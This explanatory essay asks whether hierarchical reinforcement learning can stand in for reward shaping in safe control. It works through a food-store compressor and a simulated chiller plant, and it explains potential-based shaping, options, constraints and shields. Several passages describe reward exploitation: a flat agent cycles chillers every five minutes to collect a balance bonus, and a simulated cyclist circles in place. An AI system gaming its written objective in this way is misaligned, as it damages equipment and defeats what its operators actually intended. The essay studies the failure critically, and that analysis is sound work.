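# Can hierarchical reinforcement learning replace reward shaping for safe control?

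## Rewards, time scales and the claim to be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. When the agent controls a machine, an engineer writes the formula for that reward, and the agent learns whatever behaviour scores best. Sometimes that behaviour wears out the equipment or breaks its operating limits. Engineers usually respond by adding terms to the formula and adjusting their weights until the trained agent avoids these problems. Another option is to leave the reward unchanged and use hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides control between a part that makes slow decisions and a part that makes fast ones. Judging how far this division can replace work on the reward requires some definitions, and a single machine can illustrate nearly all of them.

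### A compressor and its reward

The controller of a compressor that cools a food store can switch it on or off every five minutes. But every start wears the compressor a little, so the people who maintain it would like it to run or rest for a few hours at a stretch.

The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s' | s, a) of moving to state s' after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a, s') for that move, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. For the compressor, the actions are on and off, and the state includes the temperature of the store and whether the compressor is running.

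The state should also include the time since the last switch. "Markov" means that the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next, regardless of earlier events. A policy, the rule by which the agent chooses its action, ordinarily depends only on the current state. Without a clock in the state, the agent observes the same thing five minutes after a start as it does 115 minutes after if the temperature is the same, so it cannot follow the rule "wait two hours". A flat agent has a single policy and applies it at every step, here every five minutes.

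What the agent tries to maximise is the expected return, the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When steps are short, even a discount factor close to 1 can greatly reduce the weight of delayed rewards. With γ = 0.99 per five-minute step, a reward two hours away counts for 0.79 of an immediate one, and a reward twelve hours away for 0.24. With γ = 0.9, the two-hour figure drops to 0.08, and consequences a working day away add almost nothing to the discounted sum.

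Suppose the engineer's reward subtracts the electricity used and a penalty for every degree outside the permitted band. The agent scores best by holding the store just under the upper limit, and it can do this well by running the compressor in short bursts, five minutes on and ten minutes off, all day. The policy is excellent for the reward as written, but it will wear the compressor out early. This is reward exploitation, in which an agent scores well on the written reward through behaviour its designers did not want.

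### Two jobs under one name

Reward engineering means choosing, adding and weighting reward terms until the trained agent behaves as wanted. "Reward shaping" strictly means adding terms that guide learning, but people often use it for any reward engineering. The loose usage does not distinguish terms that help the agent find the best policy sooner from terms that change which policy is best.

For speeding up learning there is an exact result. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which additions to a reward leave the optimal policy alone. Their answer starts from a potential Φ, any function that assigns a number to each state, and pays the agent for each move from s to s' the amount

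F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

For the compressor, Φ might be highest in the middle of the temperature band and fall on either side, so that the agent gains a little reward for approaching the middle and loses some for drifting away. In the total of these shaping rewards over a run, the first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) and the second, after discounting, contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, and the later intermediate terms cancel in the same way. This leaves −Φ(s₀) plus a last term that discounting shrinks to nothing or that the designer sets to zero in the final state. The agent's choices do not affect where it started, so every policy collects the same total from the shaping and the ranking of policies does not change.

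Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proves the result through action values. With shaping, the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards changes from Q*(s, a) to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). The same number is subtracted for every action in a given state, so the best action stays the same. Shaping does change how soon useful information arrives. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner with shaping rewards makes the same updates as one without them whose initial value estimates include the potential. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at how good each state is. The practical gain can be modest. On a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found only marginally faster learning than with ordinary shaping terms, although the potential-based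 terms tolerated rescaling much better and so needed less tuning.

Klassen's slides also contain a small example of what can happen when a shaping reward is not based on a potential. A cyclist loses 1 point per move and gains 100 on reaching a goal. The designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now gains 2 points and a move back loses 1, so each round trip gains 1. Without discounting, riding back and forth indefinitely gains more than reaching the goal. A potential that rises by 3 per place would have subtracted 3 points for the move back, cancelling the bonus for the move forward. Klassen cites a real case from 1998, in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a learning agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal but forgot to penalise riding away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

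Ng and colleagues also proved the converse: an added term of any other form may make the learned policy suboptimal for the original reward, unless more is known about the process. That is a reason for caution when the original reward is right, but the compressor's reward was wrong. Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy even when that policy ruins the compressor. A penalty of 5 for every switch protects the compressor only because it changes the objective. If the compressor switches off and on again and returns to its exact starting state, the potential-based terms sum to zero (ignoring discounting), while the switching penalties sum to −10, so no choice of Φ can reproduce them.

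*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) observes that most approaches to safe learning rely on reward engineering, "effectively changing the learning objective". These rewards also need tuning. If the penalty per switch is too low, the agent accepts it and keeps switching; if it is too high, the agent never switches and the store overheats or freezes. Rewards that concern timing are especially hard to design. In *A Reward-Petri-Net Interpretation of Temporal Behavior Trees*, Schmeil, Waxenegger-Wilfing and Schirmer (2026) call reward design for long robotic tasks with temporal constraints notoriously difficult, and note that some temporal properties, such as alternating repetitions, may be impossible to express as a reward. They list hierarchy alongside reward shaping as a way to cope with long tasks. Hierarchy addresses the length of the problem and leaves the learning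 signal unchanged.

### Decisions that last

Hierarchical reinforcement learning is usually formalised with options. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced options to generalise actions to courses of behaviour that take time. An option has an initiation set, the states in which it may start; a policy, which picks the basic actions while the option lasts; and a termination condition β(s), the probability that it ends on reaching state s. For example, "run for two hours" could be an option for the compressor. It may start whenever the compressor is off, its policy keeps the compressor on, and it ends after 24 steps.

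If an option stops after a fixed time, its termination depends on when it began as well as on the present state, and Sutton and colleagues widened their definition to allow for this. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, mentions a method that needs no clock, which is to end the option with a constant probability at each step. With a probability of 1/24, the average duration is still two hours, but about 22% of runs would end within the first half hour. A compressor wears when its dwell time, the time it stays on or off before the next switch, is short, and a two-hour average does not guarantee a minimum dwell time.

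A high-level policy then chooses among options instead of actions. Sutton and colleagues show that a Markov decision process together with any fixed set of options, each carried out to its end, forms a semi-Markov decision process, in which each choice can last a variable number of steps. If an option lasts k steps, the high-level policy receives the discounted sum of the ordinary rewards along the way, r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ, and discounts whatever follows by γᵏ. This adds no new reward, since the high-level policy receives the same rewards as a flat agent would for the same behaviour, summed over each option.

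The number of decisions, however, changes a great deal. A 12-hour episode contains 144 five-minute decisions but only 6 two-hour ones. With two settings to choose from, there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible on-off sequences of five-minute decisions and 64 of two-hour decisions. An untrained flat agent that flips a coin every five minutes will switch the compressor about 70 times in an episode, and the chance that it leaves the setting alone for any given two hours is about one in eight million. It therefore almost never experiences the behaviour its operators want, whereas an agent that flips a coin among two-hour options experiences it with every choice.

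Feedback also passes back through fewer decisions. Sutton and colleagues illustrate this with route planning on a grid of four rooms. When they planned with single steps, accurate values spread from the goal by one cell per round of computation. When they planned with options that walk to a doorway, every cell in all four rooms had an accurate value after two rounds. When they moved the goal to the middle of a room, planning with the doorway options alone could no longer fully solve the task, because those options end only at doorways. Klissarov and colleagues conclude more generally that a decomposition that fits the problem speeds learning, while a poor fit can slow it or rule out the best policy. For example, a set of two-hour options is a poor fit if the food store sometimes needs cooling for forty minutes.

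The framework lets an agent soften this by keeping the basic actions available as one-step options, but the agent can then go back to switching every five minutes.

Many hierarchies use goals instead of a fixed set of options. The high-level policy issues a goal, such as "keep the store at 4 °C for the next two hours", and a low-level policy takes that goal as an input and chooses the basic actions. The goal stays fixed while the low-level policy reacts every five minutes, for instance by adjusting how hard the compressor works. The low-level policy usually learns from an intrinsic reward, which is a reward for its own subtask, separate from the task reward. In feudal reinforcement learning, an older version of this approach, a "manager" sets subgoals and rewards a "worker" for reaching them. Such a hierarchy leaves the task reward unchanged but adds a second reward, which a person or an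 algorithm has to supply.

### What counts as safe control

Safe control here covers staying within operating limits, avoiding collisions, and sparing equipment. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives typical cases where a rule must hold at every step: a robot's joint torque must stay below a maximum, since exceeding it even once can do irreversible damage, and a car must keep a minimum distance from other objects. One can check these rules by looking at a single moment, but that doesn't work for wear from switching. A compressor that has just started looks the same whether it rested for three hours or five minutes beforehand, unless someone recorded the time. Slow decisions directly affect this wear. It is much less obvious why they should help a car keep its distance, and a long commitment could hurt if conditions change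 halfway through.

Two established methods address safety without relying on hand-weighted penalties, and any case for hierarchy has to reckon with them.

The constrained Markov decision process records violations as a cost c, separate from the reward, and sets a cost limit d. The agent maximises expected return among the policies whose expected total cost is at most d. For the compressor, each switch could cost 1 and the limit could be 6 per episode. Many algorithms enforce the limit by training on the reward r − λc, where the weight λ rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls while it is below it. This is still a penalty term, but the engineer specifies a number of switches and the algorithm searches for the weight. The ordinary form of the limit applies only to the average total per episode, so six switches in the first half hour would satisfy it.

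A shield restricts the agent's actions and needs no change to the reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield in advance from a formal safety rule and a coarse model of the environment. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions or replaces an unsafe action after the agent has picked it. In the paper's example, a 100-litre water tank must neither overflow nor run dry, and its valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. Inflow can reach two litres a second, so the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close. The safety rule covers both the valve timing and the water level, and the shield accounts for how they interact. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia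 and colleagues, 2026) extends shielding to options by making an option less likely to be chosen the lower its estimated chance of finishing safely. Shields and hierarchies can therefore be combined, and in an experiment that does so, either may be responsible for the safety.

### The claim in three strengths

The proposal that hierarchy can take over from reward engineering comes from simulated industrial chillers. Wong, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Optimizing Industrial HVAC Systems with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, concluded that, compared with extensive reward engineering for a flat agent, hierarchy is "an easier and more sample efficient alternative to achieve safe behavior". That sentence can mean at least three things, in rising order of strength:

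(a) A hierarchy learns the task under a reward on which a flat agent fails.

(b) A hierarchy needs fewer reward terms, or less finely tuned ones, to reach acceptable behaviour.

(c) A hierarchy behaves safely although nothing in the reward penalises the unsafe behaviour.

Claim (a) is about learning. Suppose the compressor's reward includes a sensible penalty for each switch. A flat agent that explores by choosing actions at random incurs the penalty constantly and may settle on never switching, while an agent with two-hour options soon finds a good switching schedule. Both agents are trained on the same reward, so their returns are fair evidence of which learned better. However, the flat agent might only have needed more time or better exploration. Luo concedes in the lecture slides *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* that flat agents can also reach optimal policies, "But it may take forever!"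 Experiments are needed to measure how long a flat agent takes when it is tuned as carefully as the hierarchical one.

Claim (b) is about labour, so testing it requires a list of everything the engineer has to design. That list includes the two-hour duration and any intrinsic reward for the low-level policy. An engineer who replaces the switching penalty with a dwell time still has to choose that time, but the choice may be easier. Maintenance staff can say how long a compressor should rest, whereas nobody knows offhand whether the penalty for a switch should be 5 or 50.

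Only claim (c) would make hierarchy a safety method in its own right, and return is not evidence for it, so experiments have to measure switches, collisions or limit violations separately. If rapid switching is optimal under the written reward, a hierarchy that switches rarely cannot score higher than the best flat policy and will often score lower. Such a hierarchy is safe either because its options exclude rapid switching or because the agent could switch rapidly but has not learned to. Whether a hierarchy can correct a faulty reward depends largely on which of these is true, because further training will not remove the exclusion but may teach the agent to switch rapidly.

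## The chiller simulation behind the claim

Wong and colleagues studied chillers, the machines that make cold water for a building's air conditioning. Like the food-store compressor, a chiller should stay on or off for a few hours at a time, and operators also want the chillers to share the running hours equally. The team worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and undertook the study because of its experience with learning agents on real cooling plants. Such agents can switch equipment far too often or leave it on far too long.

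### The plant and its simulator

The simulated plant has two chillers. Every five minutes, a controller can turn each one on or off and set the temperature of its output water between 38 and 46 °F (about 3 to 8 °C). An episode lasts 12 hours, or 144 steps, while the building's heat and the weather rise and fall in regular waves. The controller has to keep what Wong and colleagues call the building temperature between 50 and 60 °F, although that range is too cold for an office and their plot shows the temperature of the supply water. At least one chiller must run at all times, or the temperature climbs past the upper limit.

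*Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator. It combines COMSOL, a commercial physics package that computes how water and heat move through the pipes, with separate equations for the machines. At each step, COMSOL supplies the temperature and flow of the water entering a chiller, and the equations return the temperature of the water leaving it. Chervonyi and colleagues compared the equations with data from a large commercial plant in the United States. They also found that the whole model reproduced a pattern plant engineers know well, in which one chiller uses less energy than two at low loads but more than two at high loads. They say that these checks are not exhaustive, and they left the transfer of an agent from the simulator to a real plant for future work.

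The equations cover heat, flow and power, but not wear. A simulated chiller can therefore start 72 times in 12 hours without damage, and the only downside of a start is the extra electricity it uses. The estimate of that extra electricity is somewhat uncertain, because the chiller equations assume steady running.

The simulator is also slow. Wong and colleagues report that each five-minute step takes 20 to 40 seconds to compute, so a million steps on a single copy would take about a year. The whole study used some 14 million processor-core hours. They cared about how quickly an agent learns partly because of this computing time, and partly because many real plants have no simulator, so an agent there has to learn from whatever data the plant produces.

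### Four terms and nine numbers

At each step the reward was

R = 30h⁵ − 25m + 4p² − 2c²

The first term is a bonus for balance, where h measures how evenly the two chillers have shared the running time so far in the episode. If x is the first chiller's share, then

h = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

which is 0 when only one chiller has run and 1 when both have run equally long. (The printed formula leaves each chiller's own hours out of the total when it computes that chiller's share. Equal use would then score 0, so the share of total running time is almost certainly what the team meant.) The fifth power makes the bonus steep. At an 80–20 split h is still 0.72, but h⁵ is only 0.20, and the agent earns 5.9 of the possible 30.

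When the number of running chillers is not one, m is 1 and the penalty of 25 applies. Without this penalty, an agent could earn the full balance bonus by running both chillers all day. The third term rewards low power use through p = 1/(1 + w/1000), where w is the power in kilowatts. Chervonyi and colleagues designed this formula to equal 1 at zero power and to change noticeably over the operating range of industrial chillers. In the last term, c is how many degrees the temperature is outside its band.

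No term in the reward counts switches. Wong and colleagues tried penalties for frequent cycling, among many other rewards, and found that agents had difficulty learning any meaningful behaviour from them. They do not report how many penalty weights they tried, how large the penalties were, or how the resulting agents behaved. This is unfortunate, because hierarchy is supposed to replace this kind of reward engineering.

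The researchers chose the weights and exponents in the formula by grid search, systematically trying combinations of values. They picked a combination that "promoted chiller switching with DMPO", one of the flat agents, and used it for every other learner. They also narrowed the temperature band by hand. The test limits were 50 and 60 °F, but the agents trained with limits of 53 and 57 °F, which worked best given the large swings in load. The hierarchical agents used the same reward as the flat ones, but that reward had already taken considerable engineering, with seven weights and exponents and two adjusted limits.

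### The hierarchy and its five rivals

The hierarchical agent has two learners, a high-level agent and a low-level agent. At any step, the high-level agent can either change which chillers are on or hand control to the low-level agent for a period it chooses, from five minutes to four hours. During that period, the same chillers stay on and the low-level agent adjusts the water temperatures. The low-level agent observes which chillers are on and how long the period will last. In the options framework, the low-level agent supplies the option's policy and the high-level agent supplies its termination condition.

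The team divided the reward between the two. The high-level agent received the balance, chiller-number and power terms, and the low-level agent received the power and temperature terms. (The low-level temperature term appears in print with a plus sign, which would reward violations. This too is probably a slip, since the trained agent kept the temperature within its limits.)

Three of the baselines were flat agents, trained with the standard algorithms DMPO, DDPG and D4PG. DMPO was the strongest candidate because, when Chervonyi and colleagues tested all three algorithms on four simpler tasks in the simulator, only DMPO found the best policy on every task. Both levels of the hierarchy also learned with DMPO, so comparing the hierarchy with the flat DMPO agent holds the learning algorithm fixed.

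The fourth rival had two learning agents and divided the reward in the same way, but its high-level agent could change the chillers only once an hour. The fifth was a hand-written rule modelled on those used in real buildings. It turned on another chiller after 10 minutes above the upper temperature limit and turned one off after 15 minutes below the lower limit. Its water temperature stayed at 41 °F.

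| Controller | What it did with the chillers | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical agent | Ran each for a few hours at a time | Within limits |
| Flat DMPO | Switched them on and off every five minutes | Within limits |
| Flat DDPG and D4PG | Ran one or both for the whole episode | Not the main failure |
| Two agents, hourly interval | At times turned both off | Frequent violations |
| Hand-written rule | Switched often when the temperature dropped | Violations |

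The flat DMPO agent finished training with a slightly higher return than the hierarchy and scored better on the balance term across 20 test episodes. In the same episodes, the hierarchy used 10% less energy than DMPO and 17% less than the hand-written rule. Wong and colleagues attribute the saving over DMPO to the energy that chillers consume when they start. The 20 episodes use different random seeds, but all come after training had converged. The team does not report how many times it trained each agent, and a second training run might have produced a different switching pattern.

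The 17% figure depends heavily on the rule the agents were compared with. That rule kept the water at 41 °F and could respond to a change in load only by switching a chiller on or off, while the learning agents could adjust the water temperature. A better rule might have left little energy to save. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) includes a different simulated plant, in which an agent chose how many chillers to run and the temperature of the water that carries away their waste heat. The agent came close to the best result from an exhaustive hourly search, but it used only 1.3% less energy than a well-tuned rule.

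The hierarchy learned faster than DMPO and reached a higher return within the first 100,000 steps, but that is still nearly a year of plant operation. To test something closer to a real installation, Wong and colleagues trained fresh agents on 28 simulated days, about 8,000 steps. Over 20 random seeds, they measured the number of temperature violations, the average time a chiller stayed off before restarting, and the average power. They marked out a region with few violations, long off periods and less power than the hand-written rule used. The hierarchy's results fell within that region, and it balanced the three aims better than any other method.

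This is the most useful evidence in the study because it measures safety separately from return. But the average rest can be long even when some rests are short. It can also make an agent look safe when it never uses a chiller, as with D4PG, whose average was too long to fit on the chart. Part of the hierarchy's score may not come from learning. If an untrained high-level agent picks handovers evenly between five minutes and four hours, the average handover is already about two hours.

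### What rapid switching earns

Wong and colleagues explain that DMPO cycled the chillers quickly to collect the balance bonus early in the episode. They do not calculate how much the bonus was worth, but readers can do so from their formula and weights.

An agent that switches chillers at every five-minute step gets a bonus of 0 after the first step, because only one chiller has run. After the second step the shares are equal and the bonus is 30. It drops to 19.6 after the third, when the shares are two to one, then returns to 30 after the fourth and falls to 25.9 after the fifth. Within an hour the bonus stays close to 30.

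An agent that runs only the first chiller for four hours earns no balance bonus during those 48 steps. An hour after it switches to the second, the first chiller has run for 48 steps and the second for 12, the same 80–20 split as before, and the bonus is 5.9. The bonus reaches 30 only at the end of the eighth hour, when the second chiller has run for as long as the first.

Summing over a full episode gives these totals for the balance bonus, less the penalty for running the wrong number of chillers:

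| Plan for the 12 hours | Total |
|---|---|
| Swap every five minutes | about 4,270 |
| Swap every hour | about 3,660 |
| Swap every four hours | about 2,060 |
| Run both chillers throughout | 720 |
| Run one chiller throughout | 0 |

Swapping every five minutes beats swapping every four hours by about 2,200 points. If every plan keeps the temperature in its band, only the power term can offset that difference, and it cannot exceed 4 per step, or 576 per episode, even for a plant that uses no electricity. A realistic saving adds far less. For a plant drawing 500 kilowatts, cutting power by 10% adds about 0.12 per step, or 18 points over the 12-hour episode. Discounting would widen the gap in relative terms, because the four-hour plan earns all of its bonus late.

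So the reward as written favours cycling the chillers, which would ruin them. Cycling was the correct behaviour for the flat agent's objective, and the hierarchy's better behaviour earned it a lower score. The table may also explain why DDPG and D4PG sometimes left both chillers on. Running both all day earns 5 points per step, because the bonus of 30 exceeds the penalty of 25, while running only one all day earns nothing.

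The reported returns are much closer together than these totals. In the episode that Wong and colleagues plot, the hierarchy did better than DMPO after its first swap at hour four. An agent that alternated the chillers perfectly would have been collecting nearly 30 per step by then, so the hierarchy would have had almost no room to overtake it. The flat DMPO agent was probably using the chillers unevenly or paying the penalty for having the wrong number on. It had found the exploit but wasn't using it fully, and a better-trained flat agent would presumably have cycled the chillers at least as fast and earned a higher return.

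Much of the incentive to swap quickly comes from the length of the episode. The running-time counters start from zero every 12 hours, so early in an episode a single step on one chiller changes the shares a lot. If the counters already held a month of equal use, a four-hour run on one chiller would lower the bonus by at most 0.003 per step, and swapping quickly would gain almost nothing.

Another fix would be to give the balance bonus once, at the end of the episode. Two six-hour runs would then receive the same bonus as 143 swaps, and the energy used at each start would favour the long runs. A flat agent might struggle to learn from a bonus that arrives 144 steps late. Still, either change would remove the incentive for rapid cycling without adding a switching penalty, so an engineer had more options than hierarchy or a long search for weights.

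### How far it was the same reward

Wong and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy could "use the same reward" as DMPO and cause less wear. The terms and weights were the same, but neither learner in the hierarchy received the whole formula. Both received the power term, so their two rewards add up to the original plus a second 4p² term. Only the low-level agent received the temperature term, so the high-level agent had no direct incentive to control the temperature beyond the penalty for turning everything off. Splitting a reward this way can change each learner's optimal policy.

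In this case, though, the split does not explain the slow switching. The high-level agent kept the whole balance bonus and gained at most 4 per step from the power term, so its own reward favoured rapid cycling just as strongly. The architecture also allowed rapid cycling, since the high-level agent could change the chillers at any step and choose handovers of only five minutes. Wong and colleagues say that the power term kept it from cycling by penalising the energy wasted at start-up. That is hard to accept as the main reason, because the sums above show that the penalty is so small beside the bonus.

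A more likely explanation is that the hierarchy seldom tried rapid cycling for long enough to learn how much reward it earned. One early swap followed by another long hold adds only about 80 points to the four-hour plan. The gain of 2,200 needs dozens of swaps in close succession, and an agent whose typical handover lasts hours will rarely produce such a sequence by chance. The flat agent produces it constantly while exploring. If so, the hierarchy was safe because it had not found the higher-reward policy. It did keep to long holds until training converged, which is some reassurance, but nothing in the design would prevent rapid cycling under longer training or with a learner that explores more widely.

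The four-hour maximum may have mattered too. The hierarchy made its first swap after four hours, the length of the longest handover. It could have renewed the handover and kept the chiller running, but an agent that picks the longest handover and then swaps would also make its first swap at four hours. Operators had already said that chillers should switch every few hours, so the designers may have built part of the answer into the handover lengths they allowed. Training the same agent with a maximum of one hour, or of twelve, would have shown how much of the wait before swapping was learned.

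The handover also lets the hierarchy time its switches. Wong and colleagues name the number of chillers on, the building temperature and the chiller power as plant measurements used as inputs. Their list is open-ended, but it doesn't include the time since the last switch or the hours each chiller has run. If those were missing, the flat agent could not have learned to swap after four hours, however long it trained, while the hierarchy could do so by choosing a duration. Giving the flat agent those two inputs would have been an easy and informative comparison.

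The hourly controller is the study's only test of whether dividing the work and the reward is enough to produce safe behaviour. It used the same reward split and learning algorithm as the hierarchy, and it failed, so division alone was not enough. The failure is strange, because the controller at times turned off both chillers to save energy, which lost it 25 points per step and could gain it at most 4. It could have swapped hourly instead and earned about 3,660 points. Because the controller did badly even by its own reward, its result is weak evidence of what a fixed interval can achieve when training goes well. A fixed interval of four hours, or a flat agent with a minimum dwell time, would have been a closer match for the hierarchy.

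The results are mixed across the three strengths of the claim. The hierarchy learned useful behaviour sooner than DMPO, which supports the claim about learning, even though DMPO ended with the higher return. The evidence partly supports the claim about labour. The hierarchy's weights came from a search on a different agent and worked without further tuning, but somebody had to do that search, narrow the temperature band, divide the terms and choose the longest handover. The strongest form of the claim is that the hierarchy can behave safely under a reward that favours unsafe behaviour. It did so for one reward in one simulated plant with two chillers, probably because it did not earn as much reward as it could have.

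### Cooling real buildings

Wong and colleagues had not tested the hierarchy in a real building, and no replication of their chiller result seems to have appeared since. To replicate it, an outside team would have to rebuild the simulator, because Chervonyi and colleagues published its design but not its code.

DeepMind had already controlled real chillers by then. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports trials with the building-equipment company Trane at a university campus and at a complex of shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The paper came out two months after the chiller simulation, but the data from one of the trials run from July to November 2021, so the trials were not a test of the simulated hierarchy. The learning agent and Trane's rule controlled the plant on alternate days for three months at each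 site. After allowing for weather and load, the agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane's rule had been improved beforehand, so it was a stronger baseline than the fixed-temperature rule in the simulation.

The reward in these trials was the negative of the energy used, with no terms for balance, comfort or switching. Safety came from 59 constraints on the agent's actions and 24 on the measurements that followed. Every five minutes the program generated up to 100,000 candidate settings, all within the action constraints. It discarded those that its neural networks predicted would break a measurement constraint, and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. The building's own control system ran further checks and could take back control.

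One constraint was that chillers should not turn on and off more than once every two hours. This made the number of chillers much harder to choose than the other settings. Before turning a chiller off, the agent had to predict whether the remaining ones could provide enough cooling for the next two hours, while most other decisions needed a forecast of 5 to 15 minutes. Luo and colleagues therefore wrote rules for the number of chillers, based on engineering knowledge and past data, and let the agent learn everything else. They call the result a hierarchical agent, with the rules as its high level.

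In the live plants, people wrote the slow part of the hierarchy, and an explicit limit protected the chillers. In the simulation, a learning agent made the slow decisions without any such limit. The live trials therefore support the idea that slow and fast decisions should be made separately, but not the idea that a learned high-level policy will switch safely without such a limit. The team could not run two versions of the controller side by side for long enough to compare them, so the savings can be attributed only to the whole system, not to the separation of slow and fast decisions.

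The trials also cast doubt on the simulation's balance bonus. Luo and colleagues considered letting the agent control the order in which the chillers take turns, but left this out because its time scale was too different from everything else. At the real plant, the order could change only every few weeks, and the running hours had to even out over several weeks. Rapid cycling in the simulation was a response to a bonus for equal use within 12 hours, which this plant did not require.

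Replacing penalties with constraints saved the engineers little work. Luo and colleagues had found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values" from the people who ran the buildings, which supports the complaint about reward engineering. But those people had never written down their constraints rigorously either. Some of the resulting rules contradicted one another and left the agent with no permitted action, and others forbade things that Trane's controller did routinely. Resolving these problems took a long time, but the arguments were about quantities that a facility manager understands, such as a two-hour minimum between switches.

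*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the trials as two live field experiments "rather than a broad durable rollout". Wong and colleagues cite DeepMind's better-known work on Google's data centres as having cut cooling energy by 40% through reinforcement learning. The survey does not count that work as a confirmed case, because a controller can predict and optimise without reinforcement learning.

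Researchers still use flat agents for chillers, with the kind of reward terms that the hierarchy was meant to make unnecessary. In *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management*, Musgrave, Bhattacharjee and Saha (2025) trained a single policy for four chillers that serve nine buildings at an Australian university. Their reward ranks the constraints and gives the agent a large penalty for the most important one it breaks. The agent can earn a positive reward only after it satisfies all the hard constraints. Smaller terms discourage frequent switching and running more chillers than necessary.

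Over a two-month evaluation, the agent used 66 megawatt-hours, 28% less than the 92 used by the plant's existing rule. It seems to have learned meaningful behaviour from a reward that includes a switching term, which Wong and colleagues' agents failed to do. But Musgrave and colleagues do not report how often the chillers switched, so their results cannot show whether the term worked. A study of heat pumps, *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026), treats the number of starts as something to control, and also uses a flat agent.

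## What theory allows a hierarchy to do

The chiller hierarchy treated the machines gently but collected less reward than was possible. A basic result about Markov decision processes implies that, under that reward function, any agent that treated the machines gently would have collected less than the maximum.

If the agent observes the full state, at least one optimal policy is flat and depends only on the current state. Sutton and colleagues note that adding options does not change the optimal return, because an agent can do just as well with basic actions. Options can lower the attainable return, however, when they are the agent's only choices. If V*(s) is the best expected return from state s using basic actions, and V*_Ω(s) is the best using only a set of options Ω, then

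V*_Ω(s) ≤ V*(s).

The two are equal if Ω includes every basic action as a one-step option, or if the options happen to allow an optimal policy.

When every optimal policy for the reward as written is unsafe, as with the chillers, a hierarchy can help only by falling short of the optimum more reliably than a flat agent does.

The result depends on the agent observing the full state. If the state lacks a clock, a hierarchy that times how long it holds each action may earn more reward than any flat agent without a memory. Metelli, Mazzolini and colleagues (2020), in *Control Frequency Adaptation via Action Persistence in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, point out that repeating each action for k steps also requires remembering the last action, so a flat agent needs both the clock and the last action as inputs to match the hierarchy.

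### What the regret formula counts

Fruit and Lazaric (2017), in *Exploration-Exploitation in MDPs with Options*, split the cost of learning with options into two parts. They measure the cost as regret, which is the reward the best policy would have collected over T steps minus the reward the learner did collect, mistakes included. Let V* now stand for the highest average reward per step that any policy can earn, and V*_Ω for the highest that a policy over the options can earn. Then

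regret in the original problem = regret in the option-level problem + T(V* − V*_Ω).

The first term is the regret from learning the best policy the options allow. It tends to be smaller than a flat learner's regret because there are fewer decisions to learn. The second term is the regret from any better policy the options rule out. Learning cannot reduce it, so it grows by the same amount at every step.

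A toy version of the food-store compressor illustrates the size of the second term. The agent observes the time since the last switch. The first five-minute step after a switch earns 9.95 points, and each further step earns 0.1 less because the temperature drifts. The written reward has no term for switches, but each one causes wear equivalent to a loss of 30 points for the owner. Switching every k steps earns an average of 10 − 0.05k per step on the written reward, and the owner's true value is 30/k lower.

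| Time between switches | Written reward per step | Value per step after wear |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 9.95 | −20.05 |
| 1 hour | 9.40 | 6.90 |
| 2 hours | 8.80 | 7.55 |
| 4 hours | 7.60 | 6.98 |
| 8 hours | 5.20 | 4.89 |

Switching every five minutes earns the most under the written reward. An agent that can only choose holds of two hours or more earns at most 8.80 points per step, so the second term is a loss of 1.15 points per step, or about 121,000 points in a year. This term is never negative when the same reward is used for training and scoring. But when the two policies are scored by their true value to the owner, the restricted agent does better by 27.60 points per step, because its options exclude behaviour that exploits the written reward.

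Under the formula, a hierarchy can also outperform a flat learner at first and then fall behind. Suppose the flat learner's regret grows as 300√T and the hierarchy's first term grows as 100√T. With the extra 1.15 per step, the hierarchy stays ahead for about 30,000 steps, or 105 days. After that, the flat learner has collected more total reward because it has learned to cycle the compressor well.

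Most research on hierarchies aims to reduce the second term. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula to argue for a more expressive set of options, which can come closer to the optimal policy. That makes sense when the reward is right, but with the compressor's reward, a more expressive hierarchy would come closer to cycling every five minutes.

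### Ruling the behaviour out

A hierarchy can avoid an unsafe optimum in three ways, and the most dependable is a hard restriction. If every hold lasts at least 24 steps and nothing can end it early, no policy over these holds can switch twice within two hours. This guarantee applies before and after training, whatever the reward. With a 1,000-point bonus for every switch, a flat agent will switch at all 144 steps of a 12-hour episode if it can, but the restricted agent will still switch at most six times.

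The guarantee holds only if every policy the options can express avoids the hazard. It also covers only the hazard the designer had in mind. For example, a minimum hold protects the compressor from short runs but does nothing to keep the food cold.

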